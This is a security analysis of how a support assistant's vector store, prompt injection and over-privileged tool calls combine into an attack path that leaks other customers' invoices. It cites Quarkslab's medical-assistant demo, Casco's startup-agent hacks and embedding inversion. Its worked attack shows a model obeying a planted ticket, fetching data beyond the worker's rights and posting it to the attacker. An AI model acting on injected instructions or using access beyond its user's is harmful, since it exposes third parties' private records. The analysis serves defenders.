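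According to *TigerVector* (2025), a system that filters after searching can reduce this effect by searching again for a larger number of texts, but this takes considerable computing time. *HONEYBEE* (2025) models the share of relevant texts found as rising with the depth of the search and then leveling off, and as depending mostly on how much of the store the user may see. Filtering first avoids the problem, but a team may not know which order its database uses. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector, a widely used PostgreSQL extension, as one that can apply the filter during the search, while *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) gives it as an example of filtering afterward. When the filter is applied may depend on the version and the type of index, and the team can find out by testing on its own data.

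Both orders keep customer B's text out of the prompt, but filtering afterward still lets customer B interfere. If B plants two tickets that outrank the help article, the search selects those two, the filter removes them, and the worker gets no help. An unusually short list of results also suggests that other customers have texts on the subject. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports the 2026 edition's warning that attackers may infer information about other customers' documents even when authentication controls are in place. Looking for short result lists may be one way to do this.

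OWASP recommends a vector store that checks permissions, but in the billing firm's case even a perfect filter can't always keep the hostile text from the model. When a worker asks about customer B's own ticket, the filter correctly lets the ticket through, along with the hostile text in it.

### Access to the store and embedding inversion

An attacker who can read the vector store directly can steal data without planting text or using the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in RAG, calls misconfigured access an overlooked risk because weak authentication or wrong permission settings can expose stored embeddings and chunks to unauthorized people. The billing firm's store keeps each embedding with the original passage and its labels, so one stolen credential could reveal every ticket in plain text, along with the customer's name. The exposure of document chunks at the consulting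 firm McKinsey shows that the danger is real. If the credential also allowed writing, the attacker could plant text under another customer's label, and the tenant filter would deliver it to that customer's sessions.

Embeddings often appear without their text in caches and in traffic between programs. Some organizations also store only embeddings and discard the text, assuming that nobody can read a list of numbers. Embedding inversion, which recovers a text from its embedding, undermines that assumption. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), the first such attacks recovered a text's words but not their order.

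The main result on recovering text from embeddings is vec2text, a method Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. One model produces an initial guess at the text from the stolen embedding. The attacker runs this guess through the embedding model that the victim used and compares the result with the stolen embedding. A second model uses the difference to revise the guess, and the process repeats until the two embeddings stop getting closer. In its best setting, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts, which are about two dozen words long.

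Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied vec2text to two commercial embedding models and an older open one. They used 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long, and counted a recovery as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Exact recovery, health-related prompts | Exact recovery, general prompts |
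|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

These rates are lower than 92%, but that doesn't mean the newer models are safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of revision and used different texts, and they warn against treating their work as a replication. Many failed recoveries were still close in meaning to the original. A small group could also carry out the attack, since training the attack for the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five graphics cards.

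An approximate recovery of a ticket's text may expose a medical question, but fetching an invoice requires the exact invoice number. If one digit is wrong, the number is useless or points to a different invoice. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the method gets numbers right, and most tickets are longer than 80 characters.

The review in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) finds that every such attack also requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Access is easy to get when the victim uses a commercial model, because anyone can pay to query it. One recent attack, Zero2Text, needs only query access and no training. Some defenders add random noise to embeddings before storing them, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack that trains one model to remove the noise before another reconstructs the text. A company that relies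 on noise should therefore test it against attacks designed to remove it.

Inversion adds little risk for the billing firm as long as its store keeps the original text beside each embedding, because anyone who could steal the embeddings could most likely read the tickets directly.

### What the store contributes to an attack path

An attacker who goes on to misuse the assistant's tools can use the vector store to keep hostile text available and deliver it into other people's sessions. The store can also reveal the record identifiers needed for a later API call.

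An injection that a user types into a chat usually affects only that conversation, but a planted ticket stays in the store until somebody deletes it, and closing the ticket on the portal may not remove the stored copy. Suppose the firm's workers make 2,000 searches a day and one in 200 returns the planted ticket. The model would read it ten times a day, or 300 times in six working weeks of five days. If each reading had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the rate measured for Claude Opus 5 on a single attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 45%, and the attacker would not have to do anything after filing the ticket. Assuming independence probably makes this figure too high.

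The identifiers come from the other texts in the prompt. The search for ticket 7731 also returned four tickets from other customers, and customers who complain about a bill often include the invoice number. If one of the five tickets is hostile, the prompt contains both its instructions and several other customers' invoice numbers. The attacker does not need to know any invoice number in advance, because the model can copy one from another ticket into `get_invoice`.

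This attack would work even if the firm replaced its short invoice numbers with long random ones. The attacker could no longer guess a valid identifier but could still get some from the vector store. A tenant filter would remove other customers' tickets from the search results, so the attacker would have to get identifiers elsewhere.

Someone who can question an assistant directly may be able to extract much more of the store. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six such attacks on fourteen models. Total leakage was roughly the share of the store that the attacker's queries reached, multiplied by the share of the retrieved text that the model repeated. If the queries reached half the store and the model repeated two fifths of what it retrieved, about a fifth of the store would leak. Models that followed instructions better also tended to leak more. The billing firm's customers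 cannot query the assistant, but the support workers' questions run the searches for them, so a ticket containing injected instructions only has to affect what the model does with the results.

### How vector weaknesses differ from prompt injection and BOLA

Poisoning overlaps with prompt injection. In OWASP's example of poisoning, a résumé contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate. The instruction is an injection, and the vector store delivers it. Either weakness can also occur alone. An email assistant that opens a hostile message directly is exposed to injection even without a vector store. A planted ticket can poison the store without containing any instruction, for example by falsely stating that the firm has changed its bank account for payments. The assistant could repeat this to a customer, and a scanner that looks for commands in documents would not detect it.

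Retrieval across tenants resembles BOLA, because in both cases a system returns an object without checking whether the requester has a right to it. A vector store selects objects by similarity, so an attacker can aim at a subject but cannot be sure which text will come back. With BOLA, the attacker specifies the object's identifier in an API request. A request for invoice 20419 returns that invoice or an error, so an attacker with a list of valid numbers can collect the invoices one by one.

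Each weakness also needs its own repair. If the billing firm added a tenant filter to its vector store, the assistant would stop retrieving other customers' tickets, but the service account could still read every invoice. If the firm instead made the billing API check each request against the customer the worker is serving, this route would no longer expose the invoices, but the store's search results would still mix 4,000 customers' tickets.

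## Broken object-level authorization when an assistant calls the API

Once a hostile ticket has reached the model and the prompt contains another customer's invoice number, the billing API determines whether the theft succeeds. The API would refuse if the attacker requested that invoice through the portal, but it returns the invoice when the assistant requests it. Whether this counts as broken object-level authorization depends on whose rights the API was supposed to check.

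OWASP's API1:2023 entry, which NetRunSecurity's *OWASP API 2023* reproduces, describes object-level authorization as a mechanism, usually in an application's code, that limits users to the objects they have permission to access. An object is a single record or thing, such as an invoice or a vehicle. An endpoint is an address at which an API accepts one kind of request. Every endpoint that receives an object's ID and acts on the object should verify that the logged-in user may perform that action on it. An API with broken object-level authorization (BOLA) fails to verify this.

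OWASP's examples cover unauthorized actions as well as unauthorized reading. An online shop platform's API returns a shop's revenue to anyone who puts the shop's name in the request. Another endpoint lists all the names, so a short script can collect sales data from thousands of shops. A carmaker's API lets drivers unlock their cars by phone but does not check that the vehicle number in the request belongs to the driver's own car. A document service deletes any document whose ID it receives.

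OWASP considers the fault widespread and easy to exploit. According to the Japanese translation of its entry, *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, this is because servers usually don't keep full track of what each client is doing and so rely on the IDs that clients send to decide which object to fetch.

### Authentication, functions and records

An API can identify its users correctly and still have BOLA. Auth0's *How Fine Grained Authorization Solves Broken Object Access Level Authorization* gives the example of a bank whose API checks that the customer's access token is valid and includes permission to read accounts. The API then returns the account whose number is in the web address. A customer who replaces their own number with a friend's gets the friend's account.

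For the billing firm's portal, the separate checks look like this.

| Check | What the billing API has to establish | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | This request comes from customer A | An outsider poses as customer A (API2:2023) |
| Function-level authorization | Customers may open invoices | Customer A uses a function meant for staff (API5:2023) |
| Object-level authorization | Customer A may open invoice 20419 | Customer A reads customer B's invoice (API1:2023) |

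With BOLA, the user is allowed to call the function but changes the ID to reach an object they aren't authorized to access. If the user isn't allowed to call the function, OWASP classifies the fault as broken function-level authorization.

Protection against SQL injection doesn't prevent broken object-level authorization. MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a widely used catalog of software weaknesses, describes a program that shows customers a list of their own invoices. The program looks up the selected invoice with a parameterized query, which is safe from SQL injection. But a customer can bypass the list and send any invoice number, and the program will display that invoice.

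Older texts call broken object-level authorization (BOLA) insecure direct object reference (IDOR). According to Auth0, the name changed because the old one suggested that the problem was the ID rather than the authorization check. MITRE does not treat the terms as exact synonyms. Its team suspects that IDOR is a part of BOLA, but says the relationship needs more research. It helps to search past security reports for both names.

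### The two-account test

The standard test for broken object-level authorization (BOLA) needs two accounts. In OWASP's current version, available as Y-Security's *API Broken Object Level Authorization* (2026), the tester creates a record, such as a purchase order, with account A and then tries to open it with account B. A properly secured API normally returns a 401 or 403 error. If the tested API returns code 200 (success) and A's record, it has BOLA.

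The tester also tries to change and delete A's record, because an API may check authorization only for reads. Endpoints that return lists need a separate test, since a request for "all users" may return records the caller shouldn't see. If only some endpoints enforce the rule, the developers probably wrote the check separately for each one and forgot a few.

An older guide, OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)*, notes that a second account saves the tester from guessing valid IDs. It also tells the tester to check that the application's business rules don't allow the second account to see the record. An automated scanner without access to those rules can't distinguish a leak from a record that two people legitimately share.

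The billing firm's portal passes this test, but the test covers only requests that customers make themselves. Neither of the tester's accounts can open the assistant, so the test never includes the service account.

### Unguessable identifiers

An attacker who knows that invoice 20418 exists can easily guess 20419 and 20420. OWASP therefore recommends random identifiers, such as UUIDs. The common random type of UUID has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10^36 possible values, so guessing a valid one is impractical.

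But attackers can find valid identifiers without guessing. In Auth0's bank example, the customer finds the friend's account number in old messages. In OWASP's shop example, the API supplies the names. At the billing firm, other customers' tickets in the vector store can supply invoice numbers. People don't keep invoice numbers secret as they do passwords, and even a random number would still appear on the invoice and in any ticket about it.

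Y-Security's *Insecure Direct Object Reference Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives OWASP's advice to check access every time and use random identifiers only as an extra layer. It also describes how to make the check hard to forget by having the program look for the requested ID only among the current user's projects, so a search for someone else's project returns nothing.

This method requires the program to know who the current user is. On the portal, that is the customer who logged in, but the current user is less obvious when the assistant sends the request.

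### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, gave a name to this problem with programs that act for other people. It describes an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output.

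Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote statistics with Tymshare's permission and debugging output with the user's, but it could not tell the operating system which permission it meant to use. On a W3C mailing list in 2022, Alan Karp described the compiler's call as having two arguments, one that should use the user's permissions and one that should use the deputy's.

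The obvious fixes were unsatisfactory. The compiler could have rejected the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added one. It could have rejected every file in its own directory, but some users might have had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare did let a program choose between its own authority and its user's, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities.

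Hardy preferred a system built on capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it. According to GNU's *confused deputy*, the problem can arise when a system separates designation from authorization. An invoice number is only a designation, since it identifies one invoice without giving anyone the right to read it.

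Plenty of programs forward requests for others without being vulnerable. MITRE's *CWE-441*, the catalog's entry on confused deputies, sets three conditions, and the billing assistant meets all of them when it reads a hostile ticket:

- The program has different privileges from whoever is behind the request. The assistant can read every invoice, while the customer who wrote the ticket can read only their own.
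- The attacker can't make the request directly. The portal refuses requests for other customers' invoices.
- The attacker can cause a request that the program was never meant to forward for them. A hostile ticket can lead the model to write another customer's invoice number.

MITRE also notes that "confused deputy" could arguably describe most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, since the vulnerable program usually has the authority already. The label alone therefore gives little information about an assistant. MITRE's more specific remedy is for an intermediary program to preserve the identity of whoever started the request and pass it on to the target.

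### A number from the model and credentials from the firm

The billing assistant does not pass that identity on, so the billing API interprets the same invoice request differently depending on where it comes from.

| | Request from the portal | Request from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the invoice number | The customer's browser | The model, which may have copied it from any text in the prompt |
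| Credentials | The customer's login | The service account's |
| Object-level check | Does this customer own the invoice? | May the service account read the invoice? |
| Another customer's invoice | Refused | Returned |

When the model writes `get_invoice(20419)`, the billing API authenticates the service account and confirms that the account may use the invoice function and read invoice 20419. More careful programming in the API alone would not change this result, because the request doesn't identify the person behind it.

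The API's log has the same gap. It lists the service account as the requester whether the model was answering a worker's legitimate question or following instructions planted in a ticket. To tell which, an investigator would have to match the log with the assistant's records, if the firm keeps any.

In an ordinary BOLA attack, the attacker edits the ID in a request and sees the response. An attack through an assistant is less reliable because the attacker edits text that the model may or may not turn into an ID. A wrong ID can also reach the API without any attack, if a worker mistypes a number or the model copies the wrong one from a prompt that contains five tickets.

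The assistant's other tool, `reply_to_ticket`, has the same weakness. It takes a ticket number from the model, and object-level authorization applies to writes as well as reads. If nothing checks that the ticket belongs to the customer the worker is helping, a reply meant for customer A can appear on customer B's page.

### Quarkslab's medical assistant

In February 2026, the security company Quarkslab published a small demonstration of this flaw using FailMed AI, a deliberately vulnerable medical assistant it built that lets patients ask about their records. The model can call a tool, `get_patient_medical_history(patient_id)`, which returns the database record for the patient number the model supplies. The user in the demonstration, John Doe (patient 1), has to log in, but the tool never checks his identity against that number.

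Quarkslab changed the instructions to the model, the form of the attack and finally the tool.

| Rule in the system prompt | Form of the request | Check inside the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about whose records to open | Typed by the user | No | Another patient's record |
| Only the logged-in patient's records | Typed by the user | No | Refused |
| Only the logged-in patient's records | Hidden in a submitted web page | No | Another patient's record |
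| None about whose records to open | Hidden in a submitted web page | Yes | Denied |

John Doe typed a plain request for the history of a patient with a different number, and the model, which had no instruction to refuse, called the tool. Adding one sentence to the system prompt stopped that request. The researchers then submitted a web page that looked like a diabetes study and contained a hidden note presenting another patient's history as necessary for the analysis. The model retrieved and displayed the record.

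The repair was a few lines of ordinary code. The tool now reads the user's identity from the login session and returns an error if the request is for another patient. Quarkslab also gives a shorter version in which the tool always returns the logged-in user's record and takes no patient number, so the model can't supply a wrong one. The researchers tested the repair with the weaker system prompt, so a stricter prompt can't explain why the attack failed.

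The lab shows less about outside attackers, because John Doe submitted the hostile page himself and read the result in his own chat. If a stranger had written the page, the stolen record would have appeared on John Doe's screen, and the stranger would have needed a way to get it out. In the billing firm, `reply_to_ticket` can provide one.

Quarkslab also used an old, small model, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, and reports no success rate. Models released in 2026 resist hidden instructions far better, and a current one might well have ignored the note in the page. So the lab is poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed today.

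Quarkslab's example is better evidence about the tool than about the model, because the tool's response depends only on the number it receives. If patient 1 is logged in and the model writes 2, the tool returns patient 2's record, regardless of which model wrote the number or why. A comment in Quarkslab's code notes that the model "could be any model here". A stronger model would write the wrong number less often, but the tool would still return the wrong patient's record each time it did. The prompt rule, as published, also refers to the logged-in patient without giving that patient's number. Unless the application supplied the number elsewhere, even a model that followed the rule perfectly would have had nothing to compare the request with.

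Quarkslab's repair is right for FailMed AI, where each patient may see exactly one record, but it would not work for every application. OWASP warns that comparing the user's ID with the ID in the request solves only a small subset of BOLA cases. Auth0 gives the example of a bank employee who should see the accounts of their branch's customers, and a regional manager who should see those of several branches. Similarly, the billing firm's support workers don't own any invoices, so the firm has to check whether the worker is assigned to the company that owns the invoice.

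### Casco's test of startup agents

FailMed AI had the flaw by design, but commercial products have had it too. In April 2025, Rene Brandel of Casco, which sells security for AI agents, attacked 16 publicly accessible agents from startups in the spring batch of the investor Y Combinator. Brandel reports compromising seven of them, each in under 30 minutes (*We hacked Y Combinator's AI agents*, 2025).

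The post describes three of the seven. Only one of those cases involved a missing record check:

- **User records.** Brandel got an agent to reveal its system prompt and the definitions of its tools. One tool fetched messages and accepted any user ID. Brandel found a valid ID in the address bar of the company's own demo video and used it to retrieve that person's name, email address, documents and messages.
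- **Code execution.** Another agent could write and run code. Brandel had it rewrite the server's main file without the security controls, which gave him administrator rights. The fault was a badly isolated coding tool.
- **Database template.** A third agent created databases from a template at a web address that the user could choose. An attacker could have supplied a malicious template that copied new users' data. This was misplaced trust in an outside resource.

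The post gives no breakdown of the other four, so it shows only that at least one of the 16 agents had BOLA, not that all seven compromised agents did. The sample was also small and limited to very young companies, which may have spent little time on security. A bank's assistant might be more secure, though its developers could make the same design error.

The messages case is still informative because a product demo exposed the identifier, and the tool required nothing else to give access to the messages. Hiding the system prompt would have made the tool harder to find but no safer. Brandel advises keeping parameters that determine the scope of access out of the model's control, and never giving an agent more permission than its user has.

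### An invoice from outside the worker's 40 customers

In the messages case, the tool clearly lacked a check. The billing firm's case is harder to classify because its API has a working check. Suppose a support worker mistypes a number and asks the assistant about invoice 31077, which belongs to a colleague's customer, outside the worker's own 40. The model copies the number into `get_invoice`. The request correctly passes the API's check because the service account may read every invoice, and the worker receives the invoice.

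The firm has to decide whether this is a violation. The assignment of 40 customers may only divide the work, and workers may be free to help with any account when a colleague is ill, in which case nobody has broken a rule. If the assignment also limits whose data each worker may see, the assistant has given the worker an invoice they had no right to read. The rest of this example assumes the assignment limits access.

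Taken alone, the billing API does not have BOLA. The request came from the service account, and the API enforced the firm's rule that this account may access every invoice. But OWASP's definition refers to the logged-in user, who in this case was the worker. OWASP also asks for a check in every function that uses input from the client to access a record. On this reading, the assistant has BOLA because it uses a number from the worker's question to fetch an invoice without checking whether the worker may see it.

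Broken object-level authorization arguably covers `get_invoice`, even though it is a function inside an application and not an API endpoint. The worker's question has to reach the assistant through some endpoint, and the invoice number arrives there inside a sentence instead of in its own field. That makes the ID harder for a tester to notice, but the worker can change it just as easily. MITRE's definition in CWE-639 also supports this broader reading, because it describes a system that lets one user reach another's data by changing a key, and the assistant and the API together form such a system.

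OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* is a clearer fit. It describes an extension that is supposed to act for an individual user but connects to other systems with "a generic high-privileged identity". Its example is a tool that reads the current user's documents through an account with access to everyone's files. The billing assistant reads invoices the same way.

Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), from the agentic list, is a weaker fit for a typing mistake. *OWASP Just Ranked Agent Identity Abuse as the #3 Risk*, by The Nexus Guard, describes the attack as exploiting trust in an agent to perform actions that the original owner never intended. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* connects the entry with confused deputies and recommends authorizing each action separately. If a planted ticket had supplied number 31077, the case would fit well. The API request and response would be identical either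 way, so nobody could tell from the API's log whether ASI03 applies.

| Category | Does it fit? | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| BOLA in the billing API alone | No, the API enforces the rule it has | Nothing in the existing check |
| BOLA in the assistant and API together | Yes | Someone must compare the invoice with the worker's assigned customers |
| Excessive Agency | Yes | The assistant's access must not exceed the worker's |
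| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Clearly only if someone exploited the assistant's rights | The firm must authorize each request for the person behind it |

The category a reviewer chooses can determine which team gets the problem. If the reviewer reports BOLA in the billing API, the API's developers can show that it enforces its rules and close the report. They couldn't fix the problem alone anyway, because the request doesn't identify the worker. The worker logged in to the assistant's application, so the assistant's developers have that information and should be responsible for the fix.

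They could add a check to `get_invoice`, as Quarkslab did in its tool, or forward the worker's identity so the API can decide, which is called delegated identity. A check in the tool is quicker to add but protects only that tool, and any other program that uses the service account can still read everything. Forwarding the identity requires work from both teams. Either way, the identity has to come from the login session, not from text the model writes, because otherwise an injected ticket could change it along with the invoice number. The support department also has to help, because no program can enforce the 40-customer rule until someone records the assignments where software can read them.

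Even if the API correctly checks the worker's permissions, an attacker can still reach some other customers' data. Suppose companies A and B are both among the worker's 40 customers, and B plants a hostile ticket. The worker is allowed to read A's invoice, so the check passes, and the injected model can still post the invoice's contents in a reply to B. The check reduces the number of companies exposed in that session from 4,000 to 40. To protect the other 39 from B, the firm also has to check that the invoice belongs to the customer whose ticket is open. The assistant then has to distinguish the rights of the service account, the worker and the customer.

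## How separate weaknesses join into one attack path

To steal an invoice from the billing firm, an attacker has to combine weaknesses in an order where each one supplies something needed to exploit the next. A hostile ticket in the vector store has no effect until a model reads it, and the service account's access to every invoice does no harm as long as every request is legitimate.

### Preconditions and results

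A weakness has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can exploit it, and a result, which is what the attacker gains by exploiting it. To steal an invoice through the assistant, the attacker needs an invoice number, and the assistant needs a tool that fetches invoices. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, separate conditions on the intruder, such as knowledge and privileges, from conditions on the system under attack.

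One weakness leads to another when its result satisfies a precondition of the other. An attack path is a sequence of weaknesses that connect in this way and end at the attacker's goal. Let *F* be the facts that are true at the start, Pre(*k*) the preconditions of step *k*, and Res(*k*) its result. Step *k* is possible if

Pre(*k*) ⊆ *F* ∪ Res(1) ∪ … ∪ Res(*k* − 1),

which means that each precondition is either true from the start or the result of an earlier step. In a path, every step after the first also has at least one precondition that was not true at the start. Otherwise the attacker could go straight to it.

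*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) gives an example from ordinary networks. An attacker uses a flaw in a file-transfer program to overwrite a computer's list of trusted machines, adding the attacker's own. The attacker can then log in remotely, which would not have been possible without the change to the list. From that computer, the attacker can attack the next one.

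Several flaws in one system do not necessarily form an attack path. Suppose a review of the billing firm finds that the portal accepts weak passwords and that the assistant sometimes quotes the wrong tax rate. Neither flaw helps an attacker exploit the other, and fixing one does not reduce the other.

The weak passwords do matter for the theft of invoices, because an outsider who guesses a customer's password can file the ticket that starts the attack on the assistant. Whether a flaw belongs to an attack path depends on the attacker's goal and on what else is in the system, so a reviewer can't tell from the flaw's description alone.

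### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows the paths an attacker can take through a system. In the form used here, each point is a position, meaning what the attacker has achieved so far, and each arrow is a weakness that takes the attacker from one position to the next. If two arrows lead to the same position, the attacker can use either.

Red teams, the testers who play the attacker, used to draw attack graphs by hand. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* reproduces one that filled a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* calls drawing them by hand tedious, error-prone and impractical for graphs of more than a hundred nodes, and uses a program to generate them instead.

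Automatically generated attack graphs can become enormous. Ammann and colleagues cite a test with five computers and eight exploits that took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows. Each point stood for a complete state of the network, so every combination of facts needed its own point. Ammann and colleagues instead give each fact one point, so the same network needs at most 229 points.

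This saving depends on monotonicity, the assumption that nothing the attacker does takes away something the attacker already has. Ammann and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for most network attacks, but they leave out cases in which somebody catches the attacker. At the billing firm, reading one invoice doesn't stop the attacker from reading another, but a strange reply on a ticket might lead a worker to delete the ticket and close the account, and the attacker would have to start over.

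In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) adapted attack graphs to applications in which several AI agents work together. Their tool's user lists facts about the application, such as which agent receives input, which agents exchange messages and which model each one runs on. The tool then applies rules about which combinations of facts make an agent vulnerable, until it finds nothing new. In a trip planner they built, an injected request makes one agent pass on a malicious web address. A research agent visits the site, and a third agent puts a dangerous location in the traveler's itinerary. The graph links the OWASP categories of prompt injection, excessive agency and misinformation.

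This example shows that a graph can describe such an attack, but not that the program would have found it. Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules for the scenarios they then tested, and the program can find only paths that its rules allow. Their list of facts for describing an application also omits whose records a tool may return. The billing firm would have to add that fact and a rule for it, or its graph would not include the theft of an invoice.

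### MITRE's chains and composites

MITRE's *Chains and Composites* defines two terms for combinations of software weaknesses. In a chain, one weakness directly creates the conditions that another needs. For example, a program may miscalculate how much memory it needs because a number grows too large for its storage. It then reserves too little memory, and the data it writes can overflow into neighboring memory. MITRE calls the miscalculation the primary weakness and the overflow the resultant weakness. One scanner may report the miscalculation and another the overflow, and both can be correct.

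A composite is a vulnerability that exists only while several weaknesses are present together, so removing any one of them prevents it. One of MITRE's composites is cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's credentials, and the site accepts the request. One component is the unintended proxy, listed as CWE-441, the same entry that covers confused deputies. MITRE also lists CWE-441 as the start of a chain.

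The theft at the billing firm fits each term only partly. Its steps have an order, as in a chain, but prompt injection doesn't create the service account's broad access. It only lets an outsider use access that already existed. All the weaknesses also have to be present, as in a composite, but they don't have to act at the same moment, and the attacker may plant a ticket days before the theft.

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) describes an attack closer to a true chain. An injected prompt switches off an application's input checks, and the attacker then sends malformed data that the checks would have rejected. In this case the injection creates the second weakness, so a developer who reviewed only the data handling would find working checks.

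MITRE's terms describe how software faults relate to each other, while an attack path also includes what the attacker knows and can reach. An attack path therefore better describes the billing firm's case, where the attack requires an invoice number from somebody else's ticket. MITRE's list, updated in October 2026, has no chain that begins with prompt injection.

### The attack on the billing firm

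The attacker is company B, a paying customer with an ordinary portal account. This is position S0, and it requires no weakness at all.

B files a ticket about a bill that has gone up. The ticket begins like an ordinary complaint so that its embedding lies close to those of the questions support workers ask. In the rest, B instructs the assistant to look up an invoice mentioned in other tickets and post the details as a reply to B, presenting both tasks as a normal part of handling the ticket. The ticket contains no invoice number because B doesn't know any except its own.

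Some days later, a support worker helping customer A asks the assistant why the March bill on ticket 7731 went up. The search covers the whole store and returns ticket 7731, B's ticket and three others. One of those three is from customer C, who is assigned to a different worker, and it quotes invoice number 31077. B's text is now in the support worker's prompt (S1).

The model would usually answer the question and ignore B's instructions. This time it follows them, so B can influence which tools the model calls and with what arguments (S2). The model copies 31077 from C's ticket into `get_invoice`. The function sends the request with the service account's credentials, and the billing API returns C's invoice (S3).

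B still can't see the invoice, because it is only in the model's prompt, inside the firm. The model then writes a call to `reply_to_ticket` with C's charges as the message and B's ticket number, which it takes from the label on the chunk. The application posts the reply, and B logs in to the portal and reads it (S4). The model may also answer the worker's question about A correctly, in which case the worker has no reason to suspect anything.

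| Step | OWASP entry | What it requires | What it yields | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 to S1, retrieval from the shared store | LLM09:2026 | A customer account, unreviewed tickets in the store, a search across all customers | B's text and C's invoice number in a worker's prompt | A customer filed a ticket. Later, a worker ran a search |
| S1 to S2, prompt injection | LLM01:2026, ASI01 | B's text in the prompt, a model that follows it | Influence over tool calls and their arguments | No separate event |
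| S2 to S3, invoice fetched with the firm's rights | LLM03:2026, ASI03, and API1:2023 if the assistant and the API count as one system | Influence over the arguments, a valid number, an account that may read every invoice | C's invoice in the prompt | The service account read invoice 31077 |
| S3 to S4, reply to B's ticket | LLM02:2026, ASI02 | C's invoice in the prompt, a reply tool that doesn't check whose data it posts | C's invoice on a page B can read | The assistant replied to a ticket |

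Some of these labels are debatable. The reply could also count as broken object-level authorization, since the worker was serving A and the assistant wrote on B's page. Whichever labels a reviewer uses, the path combines weaknesses from OWASP's LLM and agentic lists, and arguably from its API list.

The retrieval step supplies the instructions, which the model needs to reach S2, and the invoice number, which it needs to reach S3. A line of four arrows therefore simplifies the path slightly, and a fuller graph would have another arrow for the invoice number.

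Every event in the last column happens at the firm many times a day. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by a co-lead of OWASP's agentic list, describes misused agents that run legitimate tools in harmful sequences that remain "in policy". The combination would look odd, because a question about A leads to an invoice of C and a reply to B. To see it, an investigator would have to connect the search, the invoice request and the reply to one session. The injection itself leaves no event to find, because the model runs the same way whether it obeys B's text or the worker.

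Attack graphs usually treat an exploit as something that either works or doesn't, whereas a model obeys a planted ticket only some of the time. Gandhi and colleagues deal with this by giving each vulnerability a success rate and multiplying the rates along the path. For the billing firm, assume again that one search in 200 returns the planted ticket and that the model follows it 0.2% of the time. The API and the reply tool do whatever the model asks, so their rates are 1. The chance per search is

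1/200 × 0.002 × 1 × 1 = 1/100,000.

At 2,000 searches a day, that averages one theft every 50 working days. The last two factors don't lower the risk at all, although the firm's own code controls both steps and could be written to refuse every time. The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, but a ticket's wording affects both whether it is retrieved and how the model responds to it.

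### Removing one link at a time

Ammann and colleagues call an attack minimal if deleting any step would leave another step with an unmet precondition. This gives a simple test for the billing firm, which is to remove one link, check whether B still reaches C's invoice, and then check what else B could do.

| Link removed | Does B still get invoice 31077 this way? | What B can try instead |
|---|---|---|
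| The search covers only the current customer's tickets | No, B's ticket never enters a session about A | Wait until a worker asks about B's own ticket, and guess invoice numbers |
| The model ignores B's text | No | File more tickets with different wording |
| The API refuses invoices outside the worker's 40 customers | No, C belongs to a colleague | Ask for A's invoice, which the worker may read |
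| The assistant can't send anything to B | No, the invoice stays inside the firm | Look for another exit channel |

This path is minimal because every link in it is necessary. Removing one link, however, may not prevent the theft of invoices by another path. Even with a tenant filter, B's text reaches the model when a worker asks about B's own ticket, and B can guess an invoice number instead of taking one from C's ticket. The rest of the path works as before.

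The only points shared by every route in the table are the model following injected instructions and the exit channel. In a large system, nobody can find such shared points by inspection. Sheyner and Wing describe the problem of finding the smallest set of actions that a defender must prevent to keep the attacker from the goal. It is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so they use approximate solutions.

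B needs the vector store only because it can't use the assistant. If the firm opened the assistant to its customers and changed nothing else, B could ask for invoice 20419 and read the answer in its own chat. B would not need to plant a ticket, wait for a worker's question or have a reply posted. It might not even need an injection, since a plain request was enough in the weakest version of Quarkslab's medical assistant. The only weakness left in the path would be the missing check on whose invoice the assistant fetches.

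At the billing firm, direct injection can expose other companies' data because a single session can read the invoices of 4,000 companies. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* states that the impact of direct injection is typically limited to the attacker's own session. Here, that applies to the injected text, which doesn't affect anyone else's conversation, but not to the data the session can read.

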